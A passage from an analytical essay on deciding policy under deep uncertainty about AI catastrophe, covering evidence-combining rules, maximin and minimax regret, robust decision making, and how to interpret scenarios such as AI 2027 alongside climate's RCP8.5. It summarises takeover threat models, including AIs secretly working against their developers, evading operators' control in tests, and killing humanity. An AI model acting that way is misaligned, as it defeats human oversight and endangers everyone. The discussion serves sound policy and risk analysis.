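If the experts mean that the rest is ignorance, their triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. The zeros mean that neither expert has evidence against a catastrophe. The listener has no support for a catastrophe only where both experts are ignorant. That case has a weight of 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, so the combined Belief is 1 − 0.68 = 0.32.

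If they mean certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. The experts agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03, and on no catastrophe with a weight of 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict, where one expert's evidence contradicts the other's. *Dempster's rule* discards the conflict and divides the other weights by 1 − 0.29 so that they sum to 1. *Yager's rule* counts the conflict as ignorance.

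| What the experts mean by the remainder | Rule | Combined Belief | Combined Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster's | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager's | 0.03 | 0.32 |

An analyst can also discount experts for unreliability. If each expert deserves 30% trust, the analyst multiplies their certainties by 0.3 and moves the rest to ignorance, which gives [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. The two rules then give nearly the same result, with a combined Belief of about 0.08 and a Plausibility of just under 0.6.

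Both rules assume that the experts' evidence is independent. Most people who forecast AI risk have read the same papers and argued with each other about them, so multiplying their views would count much of the evidence twice. Lohn suggests *logarithmic pooling* for such cases. The analyst takes the geometric mean of each pair of numbers and rescales the results to add up to one. For the two discounted experts, this gives [0.052, 0.248, 0.7], which lies between their views instead of above them.

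Dempster's rule is least reliable when experts strongly disagree, because it discards nearly everything they said. Lohn acknowledges that it can produce paradoxes, and cites its best-known critic, the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. For example, one expert might be 99% certain that an AI will seize control of the world, and another 99% certain that terrorists will use AI to release a deadly virus. Each gives the remaining 1% to no catastrophe, and they treat the three outcomes as mutually exclusive. They agree only on the possibility of no catastrophe, which gets a weight of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The rule discards the other 0.9999 as conflict and divides 0.0001 by itself. The result is complete certainty that there will be no catastrophe, although both experts were almost sure there would be one.

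Yager's rule avoids that conclusion by reporting almost complete ignorance. But if the analyst had grouped the two disasters as "catastrophe" before combining, Dempster's rule would have made catastrophe 99.99% certain. No combining rule should be decisive when rewording the question can reverse its result. Lohn concedes that this is an important shortcoming, and that experts may be no better at judging Belief than probability. His case for asking the extra questions doesn't depend on the combining rules, because a minister can learn a lot from one expert's triplet.

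### One decision under several rules

A minister who knows that the Belief in a catastrophe is 0.001 and its Plausibility is 0.997 still has to decide what to do. The minister might have three options for dealing with a possible AI disaster that would cause $200 billion in damage, which is severe but far short of extinction. Taking no precaution costs nothing unless the disaster happens. A partial precaution costs $3 billion and would reduce the damage to $60 billion. A full precaution costs $10 billion and would prevent all the damage.

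| Cost in $ billions | No precaution | Partial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| If no catastrophe happens | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| If a catastrophe happens | 200 | 63 | 10 |
| Expected cost at 0.1% | 0.2 | 3.06 | 10 |
| Expected cost at 5% | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Expected cost at 25% | 50 | 18 | 10 |
| Greatest regret | 190 | 53 | 10 |

With a trusted probability *p*, the minister can compare expected costs, which are 200*p* for no precaution, 3 + 60*p* for the partial one and 10 for the full one. The break-even probabilities are about 2.1% and 11.7%, and the partial precaution is cheapest between them. A minister who believed the sceptics' 0.1% would do nothing, and one who believed the worried group's 25% would take the full precaution.

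**Maximin** is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, without using probabilities. The worst outcomes here are $200 billion, $63 billion and $10 billion, so the minister takes the full precaution.

**Minimax regret** also ignores probabilities. It compares options by their *regret*, which is how much worse an option turns out in a given future than the best option for that future. If a catastrophe happens, the best option was the full precaution at $10 billion, so doing nothing has a regret of $190 billion and the partial precaution has a regret of $53 billion. If no catastrophe happens, the best option was to do nothing, so the full precaution has a regret of $10 billion. The minister chooses the option whose greatest regret is smallest, which is again the full precaution.

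The two rules often lead to different choices, as the econometrician Charles Manski stresses in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026). Suppose the full precaution cost $60 billion instead of $10 billion. Under maximin the minister would still choose it, because the partial precaution's worst case is $63 billion. Compared with the partial precaution, the country would spend $57 billion more if nothing happened and save $3 billion if something did. Under minimax regret the minister would switch to the partial precaution, which is never more than $3 billion worse than the best choice.

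Minimax regret can also lead to a mix of options. Suppose a health service knows that treatment A cures between 50% and 70% of patients and treatment B between 40% and 90%. Under maximin, every patient gets A, because its worst case is better. Under minimax regret, by Manski's formula, about 57% of patients get B and the rest get A, which limits the loss if either treatment turns out to be the worse one. Dividing cases this way is less useful for AI, because one laboratory left outside the rules could cause a disaster for everyone.

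Rennels and colleagues applied minimax regret to climate policy. They built 100 models of the climate and the economy from published research, found the best path of emissions cuts under each, and calculated how much regret each path would cause if one of the other models were true. The path with the smallest maximum regret reached full decarbonisation in 2050. When they instead treated the models as equally likely and chose the best path on average, full decarbonisation came nearly thirty years later. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much caused roughly four times as much regret on average as emitting that much too little, and about fifteen times as much in the worst cases.

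Other rules use a *set* of probabilities instead of none. A minister who accepts everything from 0.1% to 25% can work out each option's expected cost across that range and choose the one whose highest expected cost is lowest. In the table, that means comparing the options at 25% and taking the full precaution. With a range of 0.1% to 10%, the highest expected costs would be $20 billion, $9 billion and $10 billion, so the minister would take the partial precaution. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, compare such a range to a committee in which each member holds one of the probabilities. They object that choosing by highest expected cost lets the most extreme member decide alone. A more permissive rule allows any option that is best according to at least one member, but with a range of 0.1% to 25% it allows all three options, so it doesn't help the minister choose.

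The law professor Daniel Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, prefers to weight the best and worst cases by how pessimistic the decision-maker wants to be. He likes this rule because elected officials would have to answer three questions that they and the public can understand: what is the best outcome worth considering, what is the worst, and how cautious should we be between them? Unlike maximin, the rule also takes a technology's possible benefits into account.

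In the three-precaution table, though, a minister who gives the catastrophe a weight of 5% gets the same costs, and makes the same choice, as one who thinks it 5% likely. Farber's rule lets officials be open about their caution, but they still have to choose a number, and their choice in this table depends on it as much as it would on a probability.

### Testing a plan against many futures

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed another approach, *robust decision making*, around 2000. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes its purpose as improving decisions rather than predictions. Analysts start with a proposed plan and run a computer model of it hundreds or thousands of times, with different assumptions each time. They look for the conditions under which the plan fails, revise it to cope with them, and run the model again. A plan is *robust*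 if it does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

Mogensen and Thorstad describe an early example from 2000, in which David Robalino and Robert Lempert asked whether governments should subsidise clean technology as well as taxing carbon. They compared policies across 1,611 combinations of assumptions about the economy and the climate. A tax with a subsidy could do better than a tax alone if people differed in which technologies they preferred, and if those technologies became cheaper with wider use or people learned about them by adopting them. Policymakers could see from the study what they would have to believe to prefer one policy to the other, though it didn't predict whether those conditions held.

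The same method can improve on the three precautions. Suppose the minister accepts a plan only if its expected cost stays within $5 billion of the best option's at every probability from 0.1% to 25%. Doing nothing exceeds this limit at probabilities above about 5.7%. The full precaution exceeds it below about 3.3%, because it spends $10 billion on a danger that is probably absent. The partial precaution exceeds it only above 20%.

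To avoid that failure, the government could start with the partial precaution and upgrade to the full one if it saw warning signs, such as AI systems evading their operators' control in tests. Suppose a late upgrade costs $9 billion on top of the original $3 billion, warning signs appear before 80% of catastrophes, and there is a 10% chance of a false alarm if no catastrophe is coming. The plan then costs $3.9 billion on average if there is no catastrophe and $22.2 billion if there is one. It is acceptable at every probability in the range and would remain so up to about 60%. At 25%, its expected cost is about $8.5 billion, less than that of the full precaution.

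The next round of testing would look for conditions under which the revised plan fails. If fewer than about three in ten catastrophes gave any warning, the plan would fail at the top of the range. The minister's advisers would then have to argue about whether an AI disaster would give warning. People who expect a dangerous system to behave well until it is too late to stop would reject the plan, and those who expect a series of smaller accidents would accept it. They might not agree, but this dispute is narrower than one about the total probability of catastrophe, and experiments could test some of it.

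Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favor robustness in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a recent RAND proposal for American policy on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people can. They want the United States to concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course the technology takes, and to keep its long-term options open. They do not propose that it try to win a race to AGI or slow AGI's development.

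*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that planners use the full method widely for climate and disaster risks, but that its suitability for the most advanced AI systems is largely untested. It is probably harder to apply to AI because analysts need a model to run. Climate economists have dozens, though they disagree about which is right, but nobody has a working model of how a laboratory's safety rules affect the chance of losing control of an AI.

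### Which futures belong on the list

All of these rules start from a list of possible futures, and somebody has to decide what goes on it. If the list included every conceivable disaster, a government following maximin would have to prepare for absurd ones. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore restricts the list to threats that are in some sense "realistic". Manski likewise says the list must be credible, and warns that decision theory doesn't account for possibilities nobody has thought of.

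Judging a threat realistic sounds a lot like judging its probability. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) raises the same objection to a proposal to protect any AI system that has a significant chance of being able to suffer. The proposal needs a threshold for "significant", and people who are deeply uncertain can't say whether a system meets it. In the study by Rennels and colleagues, the largest regrets came mostly from futures in which warming persistently slows economic growth. An economist who thought those futures far-fetched could fairly ask why they should influence the result so much.

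Counting futures has the same problem. Mogensen and Thorstad observe that analysts who call a plan robust because it does well in most futures seem to be assigning probabilities, by treating each future as equally likely. They trace this approach to an older rule, which favours the option that is best under the largest number of possible probability assignments.

With the three precautions, which option is best most often depends on how analysts space the probabilities they test. If they test from 0.1% to 25% in equal steps, such as a tenth of a percentage point, the full precaution is best in about 54% of the tests and no precaution in about 8%. If they space the tests by equal ratios, with as many between 0.1% and 1% as between 1% and 10%, no precaution is best in about 56% of the tests and the full precaution in about 14%. Both sets of tests cover the same range, and neither spacing is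 obviously wrong.

Mogensen and Thorstad think this objection may be answerable. One way is to look for plans that don't depend on the count. The plan with an upgrade was acceptable at every probability from zero to about 60%, so analysts could space their tests however they liked and reach the same verdict. They would still have to assume that the risk is no higher than 60% and that warnings are fairly reliable. Those are judgements of likelihood, but much rougher than choosing between 0.1% and 25%.

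Some economists have denied that this problem exists. Milton Friedman held that we can treat people as if they gave a probability to every conceivable event, because we can infer one from their choices. A minister who takes the partial precaution, for instance, acts as if the risk were between 2.1% and 11.7%. Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, and that this doesn't mean the dogs know the odds. He is right that an implied probability is not evidence about the world, but it can still show that someone's views are inconsistent. If the same minister also says that the risk is certainly below 1%, either the estimate or the policy needs defending.

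### When a worst-case rule is defensible

Most governments approach these questions through the *precautionary principle*, which in its usual form holds that a lack of scientific certainty is not a good reason to postpone protection against serious harm. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the principle could in theory require governments to regulate AI, because scientists still disagree about whether it threatens humanity's existence. The paper criticizes opponents of regulation for using the same disagreement as a reason to do nothing.

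Farber describes three versions of the principle that Sunstein has proposed for catastrophes. Under the mildest, regulators should take even very unlikely disasters into account. Under a stronger one, they should add a margin of safety, as people do when they buy insurance, and make it bigger where safety is cheap. The strongest is maximin, under which regulators should find the worst case and try to eliminate it.

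In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls maximin "a terrible idea" for most regulation because it is likely to leave people worse off. He makes an exception where the worst cases are bad enough, or likely enough, that cost-benefit analysis would also favour eliminating them, but maximin adds little there. It adds more where officials cannot assign probabilities at all.

For those cases, Gardiner builds on three conditions from the philosopher John Rawls. The decision-maker has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gaining more than the safe option guarantees, and finds some possible outcomes of the other options hardly acceptable. Gardiner illustrates them with a choice between two gambles, one that pays $100 or gets you shot and another that pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, it would be foolish to risk being shot for an extra $50.

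Economists have objected that only someone with an unlimited fear of loss would follow maximin, because the rule rejects a 99.9999% chance of great wealth to avoid a 0.0001% chance of ruin. Sunstein answers that this objection assumes odds that the decision-maker is supposed not to know. His reply is good when people know nothing about the odds, but it fails when they know that the chance of disaster is tiny, even if they can't say exactly how tiny. Sunstein agrees that complete ignorance is rare.

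Another objection is that Rawls's conditions make the rule trivial. People should obviously remove a possible catastrophe if they give up almost nothing by doing so, but real precautions seldom require so little. Sunstein accepts this and suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what would be lost by guarding against it. Officials can often answer both questions without probabilities. Suppose a new technology could bring $2 billion a year in net benefits, or at worst a net loss of $10 million. Maximin would require banning it, which makes little sense if the country can easily bear that loss.

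By this test, the minister has a good case for the full precaution at $10 billion, since the alternatives risk losing $63 billion or $200 billion. At $60 billion, the minister no longer has a good case. For AI, the test supports cheap measures, such as independent safety tests or a duty to report accidents, more strongly than a long halt in development. A halt would also give up whatever medicines and growth the technology would have brought, and few governments could honestly say they care little about those.

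The rule is also much less attractive when there are many dangers. Sunstein imagines a society facing 10, 20 or 1,000 possible catastrophes with unknown odds, along with other serious harms whose odds it knows, some as high as 90%. If it spends whatever it takes to eliminate one catastrophe, it may have nothing left to prevent the others or the harms it could have predicted. A government that takes AI seriously for this reason has to ask whether engineered viruses, nuclear war and supervolcanoes deserve the same treatment, and whether it can pay for them all.

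### Precautions that could cause a catastrophe

A precaution can create dangers as well as sacrifice benefits. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) considers a proposed treaty under which countries would stop any work that materially advances towards artificial superintelligence. If they wrongly refuse to sign, this could lead to human extinction. If they wrongly sign, they give up economic, military, scientific and medical benefits, and may fall behind countries that stay out or cheat. Falling behind could itself be catastrophic if a reckless government built the technology first.

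Suppose the minister adds that possibility to the table as a third future. In it, the full precaution costs $250 billion because a rival exploits the delay, the partial precaution costs $3 billion, and doing nothing costs nothing. The full precaution now has the worst outcome of the three options, so the minister switches to the partial one under both maximin and minimax regret. If someone then suggests that the partial precaution might also end in a $250 billion disaster, either rule would lead the minister to do nothing, even though nobody has offered evidence about how likely either disaster is.

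Worst-case reasoning can paralyse a government. Every option, including inaction, has some imaginable path to disaster, so a rule that forbids any such path forbids everything. An inventive lobbyist on either side can change the recommendation by describing a worse future. Officials who follow maximin can partly protect themselves by applying the same standard of evidence to everyone. Whether they accept any possible disaster or require a credible chain of causes, the same test should apply to a warning that a halt would hand victory to a rival and a warning that AI will escape control.

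Sunstein ends by defending strong protective measures where the odds of a genuine catastrophe are unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. If people take too many precautions as a result, he writes, "well, so be it". That is easy to accept for the $10 billion precaution, which at worst wastes the money, but much harder for a precaution that might start a war. In that case the minister has to judge, if only roughly, which disaster is more likely.

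## What a written scenario claims, and how likely it can be

A minister who has to judge which of two disasters is more likely usually hears about both as stories. In one, an AI escapes its operators, and in the other, a rival country exploits a halt in AI development. Before estimating how likely a story is, the minister needs to know what its author wrote it for, because people write scenarios for several purposes and the results look similar.

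### Four kinds of claim

Suppose a hospital manager preparing for winter asks four colleagues to write about flu. The first gives a 30% chance that the hospital will admit more than 500 flu patients by March. This is a *forecast*, the probability of an event that anyone can check later. The second describes the course that seems most likely, with cases climbing in December and peaking in January. The third writes about a new strain that the vaccine misses, because nothing the doctors know rules it out. The fourth imagines the new strain, a nurses' strike and a power cut in the same week, to test whether the hospital's plans would hold.

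| Kind | What the author claims | A fair criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | The event has this probability | Events the author calls 30% likely happen much more or less often than that |
| Likeliest path | No other path told in as much detail is more probable | Another path is more probable |
| Plausible scenario | Present knowledge does not rule it out | It contradicts something people know |
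| Worst case for planning | It could happen, and would test the plan severely | It is too far-fetched to prepare for, or a credible case is worse |

Only the forecaster has given a probability. The writer who described the strike and the power cut never said they would coincide, so objecting that they probably won't misses the point.

### Ten steps at 80%

Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have. The chance of the whole story is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. At 90% a step it would be 35%, and with twenty steps at 80% it would be just over 1%. Every detailed story about the future is therefore improbable, including the one that comes true, so the fact that a scenario is unlikely to happen exactly as written is not an argument against it.

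The kind of event a story illustrates can still be likely. A football fan might give an 11% chance to a 2–1 home win, think it the likeliest score, and put the home side's overall chance of winning at 60%, because 1–0, 2–0, 3–1 and the other winning scores count too. Similarly, if ten AI catastrophe stories are mutually exclusive and each has a 4% chance, the chance that one of them happens is 40%. Experiments show that people often judge the detailed story more likely than the general event.

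A long list of scenarios doesn't prove much. If a thousand scenarios each have a one-in-a-million chance, the chance that any of them happens is at most 0.1%, and a writer can produce as many as they like by changing the details of one.

### The dispute over multiplying steps

Carlsmith's four steps, which multiply to about 14%, are the first of six. He also gave a 40% chance that the power-seeking systems would go on to disempower roughly all of humanity, and a 95% chance that this would be an existential catastrophe. Multiplying all six gives about 5%, and he later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

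Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that multiplying the probabilities of a series of stages tends to produce estimates that are too low, and calls this error the "multiple-stage fallacy". In one of his examples, from August 2015, the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each, for a total of about 2%. Trump won the nomination. That alone doesn't show that the estimate was bad, but the reasoning was weak because a candidate who has survived three stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance at the fourth should go up.

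The effect can be large. Suppose there was a one-in-four chance that Trump was a strong candidate, with a 90% chance of surviving each stage. Otherwise he was a weak candidate, with a 37% chance of surviving each one. His chance of surviving the first stage is then about 50%, as in Silver's calculation. But his chance of surviving all six is 13%, nearly all of it from the possibility that he was strong.

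Multiplying is still correct if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened, as Carlsmith's are. The dispute is about whether people can estimate such probabilities properly. To judge his later steps, a forecaster has to imagine a world where companies have built dangerous systems despite the difficulty of making them safe, and consider what else must be true of the people in it. Someone who keeps picturing today's world will probably estimate too low a probability for those steps. But their estimate could also be too high, if an early accident had frightened governments into acting.

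Forecasters also hesitate to call anything nearly certain. If ten steps each have a 99.9% chance and a cautious person gives each one 95%, the estimated chance that all ten happen falls from 99% to 60%.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that expects advanced AI to be disastrous, argued in 2022 that many things must go right for humanity to survive, and that a failure in any of them is enough for disaster. If there are ten such things, each 80% likely to go right, the chance of survival is 11%. The same arithmetic therefore gives a low or a high risk, depending on whether an author describes disaster or survival as the outcome that requires many things to happen. The main question is which outcome happens by default, and multiplying probabilities cannot settle it.

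Carlsmith's chain covers only one route to catastrophe. It leaves out terrorists who use AI to make a virus, for example. Even if his 5% estimate were exactly right, it would not be the total risk from AI.

### AI 2027

The best-known AI scenario, AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, came out on 3 April 2025. In it, an American company called OpenBrain automates its own research during 2027 and in about a year goes from AI that can do all its coding to *superintelligence*, AI far better than the best people at every mental task. China steals one of its models. When staff find signs that the newest system is working against them, a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending they keep racing, and by 2030 the AIs control the economy and kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the other they slow down for a few months and just manage to keep control.

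The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI the year before because he thought it was acting recklessly. He had some credibility as a forecaster because of a shorter scenario he published in 2021, which covered the years to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by his co-author Scott Alexander, lists that scenario's few errors. For example, he expected American limits on chip exports in 2024, but they came in 2022, and he predicted a wave of AI propaganda that never came. One successful forecast doesn't show that his method is reliable, and people remember this one partly because it did well.

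The website calls the scenario "our best guess" and one of many possible futures, and says the goal was "predictive accuracy". Eli Lifland, another co-author, explained in an interview on the podcast AXRP, in AXRP's *50* (2026), that the team wrote what they thought most likely on the most important points, such as whether the AIs would turn out to have goals of their own. They then had to fill in details they knew to be improbable. Lifland recalls giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals they chose for the AIs. A story can't be more probable than its least probable part, so that detail alone limits the race ending to 20% at most, even before considering the theft, the vote or the weapon. He also puts the chance below 50% that AIs with the wrong goals would kill everyone.

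Lifland describes a further problem with always choosing the most likely next step. Suppose that each month there is a 3% chance of something very strange happening. A writer who always picks the more likely option will write a story with no strange events. The chance of no strange events in the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027 is only 37%. That path is still more likely than any other single path, since one with a single strange event in a particular month has a chance of about 1%. The most likely path is therefore unusually free of strange events, and anyone who expects the world to resemble it will probably be surprised. Lifland thinks the team should have included more strange events, though critics would then have attacked each of them.

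The team wrote a second ending partly because they feared a single one would make them look too certain. They also tried to write a happier version in which the slowdown lasted long enough to make the AI reliably safe, but couldn't find a way to get there that seemed politically realistic. The attempt was useful however likely the story is, because it showed them which part of a safe outcome they didn't know how to reach.

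### Why 2027

When the team began writing, 2027 was Kokotajlo's *median* for human-level AI, the date by which he thought it had a 50% chance of arriving. By publication, his median had moved to 2028. The team kept the 2027 date because it was still his *mode*, the single most likely year, and, as Alexander admitted, "because it would be annoying to change".

The mode and the median can easily differ. Someone might give a 10% chance to the years before 2027, 22% to 2027, 18% to 2028 and smaller amounts to each later year. The mode is then 2027, but the median is the end of 2028, when the total reaches 50%. The median for a new technology tends to fall later than the mode because the technology could be delayed for decades but can't arrive before today.

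Other members of the team had later medians, and Lifland's was 2031. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means roughly a one-in-five chance of things going that fast or faster. In its first week, *AI 2027* was therefore described as a best guess, as the lead author's most likely year, and as a fairly extreme case, depending on the source. The title mentions only the year, and although these descriptions don't contradict each other, few readers could have worked out how they fit together.

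### How people read it

The Star's column *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), published the same week as the scenario, called it "a detailed fictional scenario" but a forecast in the headline. Lifland says the scenario got more attention than the team expected and a mostly positive response, even from some people who thought it was wrong but worth reading. He blames its title for some of the fixation on dates. He had hoped for more rival scenarios, and thought the ones people sent in were less exciting than they might have been.

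The most detailed criticism concerned the statistical model behind the dates. Lifland credits a reader, Peter Johnson, and the blogger titotal with finding real faults, and the team corrected several. He rejects titotal's broader view that such exercises have little value, which is a separate complaint. A bad model is a good reason to distrust the predicted year, but it has little bearing on whether the race between the two countries could unfold as described.

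In the winter of 2025–26, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast for the end of humanity. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objects that the reports implied a confidence the authors never had, and compared the old mode (the most likely year, 2027) with new medians or with a new model's output. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, so starting from 2027 made the change look a year longer. The authors concede that they hadn't displayed their old medians very prominently.

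| Median date for human-level AI, as given in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

### How the dates have moved since

Lifland and Kokotajlo could grade their AI 2027 scenario because it included many numerical predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they estimated that the measurable parts of AI progress had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, later revised to 75%. The best score on a test of fixing real software bugs was 74.5% in mid-2025, below the predicted 85%. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. By August 2026, the AI Futures Project put the overall pace at 70% to 90% of the scenario's, but found no sign of the major Chinese push that the scenario describes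 in mid-2026.

Their forecast dates were already moving earlier again. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for AI that fully automates coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Then METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this had been below 4% even in their most aggressive model.

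All of them now expect an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all mental work before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. The authors did not apply this assumption consistently before August 2026, so doing so now may explain part of the difference from their older dates.

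An update this large deserves some caution when it rests mainly on one report. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research, but people who expect a slow transition mostly doubt that automated research would quickly produce AI that excels at everything else, where useful data may be harder to collect. METR's evidence therefore raises one factor in the multiplication but not the next. If the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 rises from 20% to 70%, it is sensible for someone who gives the next step a 50% chance to go from 10% to 35% overall, and for someone who gives it 5% to go from 1% to 3.5%.

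In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) collected other forecasters' reactions that November. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, thought an AI takeover was possible within six to twelve months, but many others remained sceptical.

### Five scenarios without odds

*The future of AI*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, presents five scenarios, each with two endings. The scenarios vary mainly in whether AI research speeds itself up or levels off, and in whether one actor or many control the most advanced systems. In *Plateau*, companies run out of good training data and AI settles into useful but narrow jobs. In *Big AI*, a few firms sell agents that everyone comes to depend on. The scenarios are meant for testing policies. The think tank chose them for variety as well as plausibility, and gave none of them a probability.

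This avoids the trouble *AI 2027* had with its title. Nobody could report that the Centre had postponed anything, and an official who tests a law against all five scenarios may find that it works in four and fails badly in one. But the official still has to decide how much that failure matters, and has no odds to go on. The Centre never said the five were equally likely, though without odds a reader would naturally assume about 20% each. The Centre also doesn't leave likelihood out altogether, since its summary says that futures in which AI disrupts little are "unlikely".

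When a scenario comes with odds, readers can also see when those odds are out of date. In *Plateau*, progress has flattened by late 2026. METR reported an acceleration that autumn, which makes the scenario much less likely than when the Centre wrote it, but readers have no earlier probability to revise.

### The argument over probabilities, and RCP8.5

Planners have argued for half a century about whether to attach odds to scenarios. Pierre Wack, who led scenario work at the oil company Shell in the early 1970s, distrusted forecasts because he thought they failed just when managers needed them most. Many planners in his tradition refuse to give odds because they fear managers will prepare for the scenario rated most likely and forget the others.

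Climate researchers had the same argument in public. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, released 40 scenarios of future emissions and deliberately gave no probabilities. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected that policymakers, who knew less than the scientists, would make up their own. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped write the scenarios, replied that scientists get probabilities from repeated measurements, whereas emissions depend on choices that people have yet to make.

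Schneider's fear came true with a later scenario called RCP8.5. It was the highest of four pathways that climate modellers adopted around 2011, and it was named for the extra heat trapped by 2100, 8.5 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. The scenario assumed a population of 12 billion, slow technical progress and about five times as much coal use by the end of the century. When it was written, it was near the top of the published range for a world without climate policy. Because it assumed no such policy, many scientists, officials and journalists called it "business as usual", and then treated it as what would happen if governments did nothing more.

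In 2020 the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters complained in *Nature* that hundreds of studies had presented this extreme case as the likely one. They thought existing policies would lead to about 3°C of warming, compared with nearly 5°C under RCP8.5. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended the pathway the same year because total emissions since 2005 had stayed within 1% of it. That is a fair point about past emissions, but most of the coal boom in the pathway comes in later decades. In its 2021 report, the IPCC judged emissions that high unlikely.

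RCP8.5 was a reasonable scenario for an engineer who wanted to know whether a sea wall would survive a very bad century. An economist who used it as the baseline for a carbon tax would exaggerate the tax's benefits, because much of the damage it appeared to prevent was never likely. The scenario was the same in both uses, but the economist treated it as a forecast. *AI 2027* can be misused in the same way. A laboratory could sensibly ask whether its security would stop the theft in the story, but a government that set its budget as if the whole story were the expected future would be repeating the economist's mistake.

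### Turning scenarios into questions

In the article *A Better Crystal Ball*, J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who pioneered forecasting tournaments, proposed a way to combine scenarios with probability forecasts. Planners first write several very different scenarios. For each one, they look for events in the next year or two that would be more likely if the world were heading that way, and write questions with clear deadlines about whether those events will happen. Forecasters then estimate the probability of each event and revise their estimates as news comes in.

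Suppose an official gives a 30% chance to a fast scenario like *AI 2027* and 70% to a slow one like *Plateau*. One question in the cluster might be whether, within a year, independent testers will find that AI has sped up a leading company's research by half. The official thinks this has a 60% chance in the fast scenario and 5% in the slow one, so 21.5% overall. A yes would raise the chance of the fast scenario to about 84%, and a no would lower it to about 15%. The official can also learn from forecasts before the deadline. If good forecasters put the chance of a yes at 27%, that implies a 40% chance of the fast scenario under the official's estimates for each scenario.

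In practice, no single answer should count for that much, so the proposal calls for clusters. The official must also avoid counting the same evidence twice, since a company with faster research will probably have higher revenue and better test scores too.

*Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* (Tetlock and Scoblic, 2021) responds to six commentaries on the idea. Several commentators doubted that it could work under deep uncertainty. For AI, that doubt applies to some parts of a scenario more than others. A public forecasting series now includes questions about milestones from *AI 2027* in AI abilities, the race with China and government oversight, and forecasters can estimate the odds of many of them. Questions about revenue and coding scores can show whether events are keeping pace with the scenario. But its two endings share the same history until the committee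 votes, so an official who had followed every question and had good answers about pace would still be unsure whether to expect the ending in which people keep control or the one in which nearly everyone dies.

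## Why detailed scenarios seem more likely than they are

Each step an author adds to a scenario makes it less likely, but can also make readers believe it more. An official who finishes *AI 2027* with a clear picture of the stolen model and the committee's vote may think catastrophe more likely than its arguments justify. People tend to judge an outcome more likely when its description includes a fitting cause or when they can picture it easily. Strong fear, by contrast, may leave a person's estimate of the odds unchanged but make them give those odds less weight.

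### The forecasters in Istanbul

In July 1982, 115 people at an international forecasting congress in Istanbul estimated the chance of an unlikely event in the following year. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports that one group, asked how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations completely, gave an average answer of 0.14%. Another group, asked how likely it was that Russia would invade Poland and that the superpowers would suspend relations, gave an average answer of 0.47%. The second estimate was more than three times as high, even though a suspension must be at least as likely as an invasion and a suspension together.

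Other questions produced smaller gaps. The analysts gave a 30% fall in American oil consumption a 0.22% chance on its own, and a 0.36% chance when the description added a dramatic rise in oil prices. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that this gap was small because a large fall in consumption already brings high prices to mind. Among 245 Canadian students, the average estimate was 2.2% for a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and 3.1% for such a flood caused by an earthquake in California.

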